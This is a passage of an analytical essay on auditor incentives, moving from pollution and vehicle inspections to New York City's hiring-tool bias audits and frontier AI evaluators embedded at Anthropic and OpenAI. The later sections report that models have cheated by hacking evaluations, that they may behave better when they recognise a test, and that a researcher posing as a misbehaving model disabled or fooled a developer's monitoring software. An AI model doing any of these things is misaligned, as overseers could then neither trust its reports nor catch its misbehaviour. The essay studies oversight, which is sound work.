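| Chile | Driver | Capped | Roughly weekly visits | Nearly 10 points more passes after a rival entered |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Fixed, covering the average cost | 20% of readings repeated | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |

These markets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested a fixed fee in each combination. But the evidence suggests that fixing the fee protects the work only if the client cannot choose the tester and someone checks what the tester did. Otherwise the tester can keep the money and skip the work, or attract clients by being lenient.

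### AI assessments that someone else can repeat

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney in the same way. The closest equivalent in AI is running a fixed set of prompts on a fixed version of a model and scoring the answers with software. A second assessor can repeat that test for little more than the cost of computing, so automation makes both audits and back-checks cheaper.

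Two honestly conducted runs of the same test may still give different results, because a model's answers vary. If a model fails 5% of 1,000 prompts, a second run would rarely differ by more than about two percentage points by chance alone. An assessor that had reported a 1% failure rate for that model would need to explain the difference.

The developer would have to keep the tested version available, with the same settings and safeguards, and must not know the back-check's prompts in advance. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits with the plants, which could run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a developer that knows the prompts can train its model to handle them. New prompts avoid this problem but make the two results harder to compare.

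Other assessments depend more on judgement:

| AI assessment | Possible back-check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically scored answers to fixed prompts | Run the prompts again on the same version | The prompts may test the wrong thing |
| Statistics about a system's past decisions | Recalculate them from the original records | The records may be incomplete |
| Whether a company followed its own safety policy | Trace a sample of steps to dated records | Staff may have followed a weak policy |
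| Expert attempts to get past a model's safeguards | Give a second team the same access and time | One team may simply be more skilled |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Ask another expert to review the evidence | Both experts may be wrong |

When two expert teams disagree, a regulator cannot assume that one of them cut corners. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and waits to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give an AI assessor a model with a planted fault. This would test whether the assessor finds faults, even where the work depends on skill, but only faults that someone knows how to plant, and only if the assessor cannot tell it is being tested.

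Paying for accuracy would also be risky where only part of the work can be repeated. Gujarat's auditors had to measure pollution and recommend ways to control it, but their bonus depended only on the measurements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether their advice improved. An AI assessor with a similar bonus would have reason to focus on getting accurate test scores and spend less time considering whether it had chosen the right tests. Fee pressure would have the same effect, since nobody can easily tell when an expert has thought about a problem for two days instead of ten.

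### Random assignment with few assessors

Parts of the AI assurance market could come to resemble Gujarat's audit market, which had around 40 audit firms, hundreds of plants and fairly standard work. Britain already has dozens of specialist firms, and many companies sell AI tools for routine purposes such as hiring or lending. An accreditation body could collect a fee from each seller and assign it a qualified assessor at random.

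The most capable models are harder to fit into such a scheme. METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research have different specialities, so they cannot simply replace one another. If only two organisations can properly test for biological risks, random assignment still gives a developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers, and if only one can, random assignment is impossible.

Assessors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a long time, as it does in financial audit. A developer might reasonably refuse to give a particular assessor access to its most sensitive systems, but unlimited refusals would let it choose its own assessor again.

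With so few candidates, whether the developer controls the choice matters more than whether it is random. A public body could pick an assessor for its expertise and pay it from a levy on developers, much as listed companies fund the inspectors of financial auditors. The body would have to update its fees as automation changed the cost of the work. The researchers in Gujarat could base their fees on what the regulator itself charged for taking samples, but no such price list exists for testing a new AI model.

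In Chile, the first competitor did the most damage to inspections, so a market in which developers choose between just two or three assessors could have the same problem. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by public tender, so that firms compete for the contract rather than for individual drivers. If that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning drivers to stations and charging them to switch.

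A single assessor for all advanced AI would be riskier than a single inspection firm in a Chilean town, because vehicle inspection is fairly standardised and methods for testing AI are still developing. One assessor's blind spot would affect every report, and a government would find it hard to dismiss the only organisation able to do the work.

A more practical arrangement would let developers keep choosing and paying their main assessor, while a public body selects and pays another to repeat a random part of the work. Duflo and colleagues considered back-checks like these a weak incentive when clients can still rehire a lenient auditor. The public body would therefore also need the power to bar assessors whose results were repeatedly contradicted by back-checks, which a licensing scheme could provide.

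## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools: a required AI audit that software can calculate

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to pay outsiders to assess hiring tools, including how often a tool selected men and women. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law to create a system of third-party algorithm audits, and it took effect before Illinois passed its mandate for AI developers. Anyone with a tool's records can recalculate its selection rates, and software can do all of the required arithmetic, so the law shows what auditors sell when the compulsory part of an audit costs almost nothing.

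### Which employers need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It covers only tools that produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation using inputs and weights chosen at least partly by a computer. It also applies only if the employer or agency relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

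Two employers can use the same tool and have different duties. On a plain reading of the rules, an employer that gives the tool's score 51% of the weight and an interviewer's rating 49% needs an audit, but one that weights them equally does not. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights. The company that sells the tool does not have to get an audit.

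An employer covered by the law must have had the tool audited within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor needs no licence or qualification, and the employer can choose and pay anyone who meets these conditions.

The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

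### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

Selection rate = number selected / number of applicants

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 24 of 120 women, or 20%, and 45 of 150 men, or 30%. The impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, and for men it is 1.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select 29 women instead of 24 to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

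If the tool were equally likely to select women and men, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. A careful auditor would want more data before concluding that the tool was biased, but the law does not require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way.

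The city's example has two sex categories, seven racial and ethnic categories and 14 combinations of the two. That makes 23 groups, each with one rate and one ratio, so the calculation takes 46 divisions. A spreadsheet can do them in an instant, whether there are 270 applicants or 270,000. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built for the purpose. The difficulties they list include unreliable data and the choice of metrics.

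### What the calculation leaves out

The expensive questions about a hiring tool are mostly ones that the law does not require an auditor to answer:

| Question | Required by Local Law 144 | Work needed for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select some groups less often? | Rates and impact ratios by sex and race | A spreadsheet |
| Are the records complete and accurate? | A count of people whose sex or race is unknown | Tracing a sample back to the original applications |
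| Do the scores predict who will do the job well? | Nothing | Comparing scores with the later performance of people hired |
| How do recruiters use the scores? | Nothing beyond the rates | Interviews and hiring records |
| Does the tool disadvantage older or disabled applicants? | Nothing | Collecting more data |

Practising auditors set out fuller criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) and argue that mathematical measures alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

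An audit can follow the rules and still miss a serious problem. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. To discover this, the auditor would have to ask how the employer used the scores.

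Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83% of the audits were missing data on some applicants' sex or race. Suppose another 30 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 24/150, or 16%, and their impact ratio to 0.53. If the tool selected all 30 instead, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

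Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assigns all the missing people to one group. When the researchers assumed the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that other auditors filled gaps in the data by inferring race and sex from people's names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

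An auditor can use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Even with correct arithmetic, neither audit could show how the tool treated real people.

### What bias auditors sell

There appears to be no independent record of what bias auditors charge. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024, including some from law firms, data science firms and compliance software companies, but report no fees. So we don't know whether prices have fallen, or how much of the saving from software has reached employers.

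According to the interviews, getting data from the tool's vendor was often harder than analysing it, because vendors worried about confidential information and the law didn't require them to cooperate. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Software that speeds up the calculation does little to shorten these negotiations.

Auditors also had a lot of discretion over which records to use. The same interviewee said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee denied doing this, but a reader of the published summary could not tell whether an auditor had.

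Many interviewees offered services beyond the audit, including data preparation, legal advice, staff training and advice on reducing bias. Two said these services were more lucrative than an audit, which a client might buy once a year. Both worked for companies that prepared clients for audits and did not call themselves auditors, so their comments are weak evidence of how profitable the audits were. But Groves and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, these services are becoming the main business.

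Selling other services to a client gives an auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it, as consulting did in company auditing. US financial audit rules list services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit, but the city's rules have no such list. Interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor could also give advice, and some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor.

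The market for published audits is small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, which produced an average of four reports each over 16 months. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. They found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, and almost all of these used the same auditor both times. Employers therefore don't seem to have shopped around much, although an employer could have used a rival's offer to get a discount from its existing auditor.

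Employers can also share the cost of an audit. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and each can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This avoids repeating work, but it can hide how one employer uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers. DCI produced all of these reports, and nearly all covered tools from the vendor HireVue. Shared data may explain the identical results, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

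### How many employers comply

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and applicant notices in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers in case the search had missed anything. Eighteen employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit, or about 5%.

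The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. They might not have used such a tool, might have decided the law did not apply, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

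Several auditors told the research team that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore risk the fine rather than publish evidence that could be used against it.

The published results in that study were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a small group can have a low ratio by chance. But employers clearly do publish some unfavourable results.

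### The comptroller's review and the city's response

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

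The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT supplier, reports two complaints in two years. Few applicants would know they had anything to complain about, because an employer that ignores the law also gives them no notice.

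Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the most detailed account of the city's response. They write for DCI, a leading bias auditor that would gain from stricter enforcement. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and consult the city's technology office. But it said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

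Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities. His others include pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into checking bias audits.

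### Scope, enforcement and price

Few employers publish their audits, and most published audits contain little beyond the required figures. The law's narrow scope is the best-supported explanation for both. Nearly all the employers that answered Wright and colleagues said they were exempt, and auditors complained of "huge loopholes" in the definition of a covered tool. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the sex and race categories that the law specifies. However, employers have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they are exempt, and nobody has checked how many of the 23 that said so were right.

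Weak enforcement better explains why published audits break the rules. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, even though employers must publish it. The department also missed problems in documents it had already reviewed, finding one potential violation where the comptroller found 17. Stricter enforcement could correct these problems and make employers that have wrongly exempted themselves comply. It would not make auditors check whether a tool's scores predict good work, because the law does not require that.

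Price competition may have contributed, but there is little evidence that it did. Some interviewees said that clients first asked whether the audit was a good use of resources, and some clients probably want only the badge, as many SOC 2 customers do. No study has linked a low fee to a worse bias audit or shown an auditor dropping checks to keep a client. The legal minimum was also low before any client negotiated. An auditor that checks the underlying records has to charge for the extra time, so a competitor that only runs the calculation can offer the same legal compliance for less.

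Some clients pay for more, since the published reports range from bare tables to wider assessments of how a company manages its tools. The city could find out how much price matters by requiring each summary to include the auditor's fee, hours worked and checks performed. Researchers could then see whether cheaper audits came from better software or from auditors who accepted the client's data without checking it.

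## Evaluators of frontier AI models: who funds them and what automation can replace

New York's bias auditors sell a calculation that a spreadsheet can do. Testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is much harder to automate, and some organisations do it without charging. METR, one of the best known, takes no money from AI companies, so they can't press it to lower its fees. Developers can still influence how much checking METR does, because they control what it can examine.

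### Who pays for the testing

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, but the companies it assesses cover one of its costs in kind by providing "significant free tokens", the units of text by which they bill the use of their models.

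METR does not seem short of money. Donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, the new commitments would pay for about 14 lines of work for a year.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment for a six-week assessment at OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Transluce published the terms in November 2026 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

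Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assessment closely resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that hoped for such an offer would have far more to lose from a harsh report than an auditor worried about next year's fee. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it isn't seeking a sale.

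When an assessor charges nothing, a cut in checking would mean fewer people or shorter visits rather than a lower fee, so staff time is the better measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a recent METR assessment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR interviewed about 15 staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which would be about 100 person-weeks if all work full time.

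### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, define four levels of assurance. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where assessors rely more on what the company tells them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting external testing earlier. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July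 2026. The problem arose well before final testing, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

In September, after details of the attack emerged, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Both have also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use independent assessors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

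Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements better than any company auditor does. The operational requirement is harder to meet, because an embedded evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do its work.

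OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four assessors. The table shows what each of the five assessments at the two companies covers.

| Developer | Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and its internal use of them | No veto; Anthropic decides what falls in the redaction categories |
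| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
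| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

These terms are looser in some respects than a financial auditor would accept, and stricter in others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Financial auditors usually say little in public about what a client withheld, unless it was serious enough to affect their opinion.

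Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

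OpenAI replied, correctly, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to tell an assessor about a skipped safety test may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation beforehand, so advance approval probably prevents some of the most useful interviews.

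### Choosing what to test and building the tasks

An evaluation has roughly six steps. The evaluator chooses what to test, builds the tasks, runs them, reads the transcripts of what the model did, judges what the results mean, and reports them. Automation has helped most with the middle steps.

Models are poor at the first step. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The researchers may have high standards, and the result would be more informative if we knew what share of their colleagues' ideas they reject. But it fits a wider pattern. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, whereas nobody can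 quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The second step, building the tasks, is partly a software project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents can finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify, so an evaluator can probably have an agent write much of the code for a test. Making the test hard enough is more difficult. In June 2026, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do (METR 2026). The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

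Harder tasks also cost more to calibrate. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and its original results showed that the length of the tasks frontier models could complete doubled every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year. Suppose an evaluator has 40 tasks that each take an expert 8 hours, and pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one:

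Cost of human comparison = 40 × 3 × 8 × $100 = $96,000

If the models keep improving at the same rate, the evaluator will need 64-hour tasks a year later, and the same comparison will cost $768,000. The evaluator could save money by estimating how long people would take instead of paying them to try. METR's latest task set includes much longer tasks with estimated human completion times, which makes the test affordable but its results less certain.

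### Running the tasks and reading the transcripts

Software does nearly all the work of running the tasks. METR has released its platform, Hawk, which anyone can use to run evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit already uses it. The main remaining cost is computing, which rises with the length of the tasks.

For example, suppose one attempt at an 8-hour task uses $20 of computing. An evaluator that makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks spends $8,000. If computing use grows in proportion to task length, the same number of attempts at 64-hour tasks costs $64,000. If the price of computing halves in the meantime, the bill is still $32,000, four times the original.

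The evaluator may also have to run each task with several harnesses, the software that surrounds a model to make it an agent. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said that assessing a complete agent remains expensive, EconoTimes reported. A developer that provides free tokens pays much of this cost and can also limit how many attempts the evaluator makes.

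A score from this process may still be wrong. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated, for instance by hacking the evaluation. A person or an automated system has to read the transcripts to detect such cheating.

Reading transcripts is a good candidate for automation because there can be many of them and few may show a problem. If a model misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000, a person who reads 500 at random has a 39% chance of seeing at least one example. They would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

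Now suppose software reads 100,000 transcripts, flags 60% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 60 of the 100 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, a person will need about 265 hours, or between six and seven working weeks, to review them. The evaluator finds much more than it would by reading a sample, but the software doesn't save it much labour. An evaluator under pressure could lower the software's sensitivity so that it flags fewer transcripts, and nobody reading the final report would notice.

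METR mostly used the free tokens from its recent Anthropic assessment for data analysis, so models already do some of this kind of work. But automated readers can fail. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. Both systems were developers' tools, but evaluators' tools also have to recognise bad behaviour in a long record of an agent's actions.

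### Judging the results

As tests become too easy, evaluations rely more on judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Surveying people who use a model every day is cheap and reasonable, but their answers are hard for an outsider to verify.

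METR's November assessment shows how much interpretation remains even with good data. METR tried to estimate how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own progress. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of model capabilities, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" as its main estimate but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, Bot Mutiny reports. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Software can calculate these ratios, but people who knew the company and the benchmarks had to decide how much weight to give them.

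METR has also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

These results are a reason not to let a model decide alone what an evaluation means, but they come from scoring philosophy, which is a different task from judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. An evaluator making that judgement has scores and transcripts. A model given the same evidence might do better than it did on philosophy, or it might be too easily persuaded by a developer's explanation of an awkward result. An expert could also use a model to find counterarguments and reach a sound judgement faster.

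An evaluator could check a model's judgement before relying on it by comparing the model's yes-or-no verdicts on 100 past cases with the verdicts its own experts have already given. Suppose 60 of them match. Coin tosses would match at least that many only about 3% of the time, so the model is probably doing better than chance. But it would still contradict the experts in 40 cases, which is far too many for it to replace them.

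In the last step, reporting, only drafting the text is easy to automate. METR spent most of the reporting time for its first industry-wide risk report on negotiation with four developers. It wrote a private report for each, waited for them to approve the release of non-public information, wrote the public version and sent them a draft a week before publication.

### Pressure without a fee

A company that wants its auditor to check less can pay for fewer hours. An AI developer can limit how much even an unpaid evaluator checks by giving it less time, a narrower subject or less access.

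Time affects how much an evaluator can find. METR called its Mythos 5 test preliminary. It used a minimal set of tasks, had the same kind of remote access as customers, and received a little extra information from Anthropic. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A longer evaluation could have included the harder tasks that METR wanted. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December and include the Christmas holidays.

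The scope of an evaluation can prevent the evaluator from publishing what it finds. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. If the internal model deceives its users more often than the released models do, Transluce can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Customers and regulators will not learn of it from Transluce's published report.

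OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests, and approves Transluce's staff. A developer has legitimate reasons to screen people who will see its secrets, but a company that could reject its auditor's staff one by one could easily remove the most persistent. Transluce's best protection is its right to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Pressure can also work without any refusal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR admits in it that needing good relationships with these companies affected its decisions. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.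 It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and omitting weak claims is often good practice. But if an evaluator holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, its report will be too favorable, even if every sentence is true.

This is the reporting half of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, and the quasi-rent an evaluator could lose is future access. A company auditor with 100 equal clients loses 1% of its business if one leaves. Four developers took part in METR's risk report, so losing one would have removed a quarter of the developers it covered. An evaluator that assesses four developers equally depends on each for 25% of its work, well over Europe's 15% threshold for dependence on one client, even though it receives no fees.

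The shortage of experts gives evaluators some bargaining power. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website and has taken on assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire have different specialities, so a developer that lost one could not easily replace it with another. A developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny would also be embarrassed if its best-known evaluator quit. But where no law requires the assessment, the developer is in the stronger position, because if the relationship breaks down it can still release its model, while the evaluator has nothing to publish.

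### Reputation, philanthropy and public institutes

Defenders of this system can reply that evaluators have the right incentives without a fee, because their donors want the truth and their reputation is their main asset. An evaluator caught covering for a developer would lose its funding, staff and influence, much as the auditor in DeAngelo's argument would lose its other clients.

METR's recent conduct supports this reply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after METR staff finished an assessment inside Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that put access first would not have published that. METR was also frank about the limits of its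 own risk report, which is how outsiders know about the omitted claims.

In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up their work. That reason is believable, since the report is about how Anthropic speeds up its research. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But METR's reputation doesn't let readers check those conclusions, and METR said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

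Redactions were less of a problem when evaluators had less access to confidential information. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. Deeper access lets an evaluator discover more, but more of the evidence is then secret, so readers have to take more on trust.

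Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial audit rules would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. But in a field this small, most qualified candidates will know people at the developers, and excluding them all would leave very few evaluators. The argument about authority is stronger, because METR's disagreement over the warning threshold did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

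Philanthropy protects evaluators from fee pressure better than it protects them from changes in the AI industry's fortunes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of philanthropic funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. METR reduces its exposure by refusing money from developers' employees. But other donors' wealth may also rise with AI companies' share prices, and those donors could give less after prices fall, or be less willing to fund an evaluator whose findings might lower them. There is no sign that any donor has tried to influence METR's findings in this way.

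Donors also have no rival bids to quote, which are a company client's main means of pushing down an auditor's fee. They are more likely to fund the wrong work. A donor can see a new benchmark or a published risk report, but not the extra month an evaluator spent looking for a problem without finding one.

Public institutes could provide money and access that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The British institute already funds METR and tests models itself. But public bodies have weaknesses too. The newsletter Transformer ran the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and the PCAOB's recent cuts show how quickly a government can weaken an inspector. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. Developers can offer useful advice on secure access, but they should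 not decide how independent their evaluators need to be.

The reply is therefore more convincing about METR's honesty than about its thoroughness. METR's reputation gives it a strong reason not to publish anything false, and donations let it refuse a developer's money. But neither makes up for time, access or publishable evidence that a developer withholds.

Fee pressure could still reach this market if developers start paying for assessments that the law requires. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. Without such a model, a commercial assessor could run a standard set of tasks, use software to review the transcripts and charge a small fraction of the cost of keeping six experts inside a company for four months. Its report could cover thousands of test runs and look more thorough than METR's. Software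 would save money on the steps it does well, but a developer comparing the two prices would have little reason to pay for the judgement that the cheaper assessor left out.

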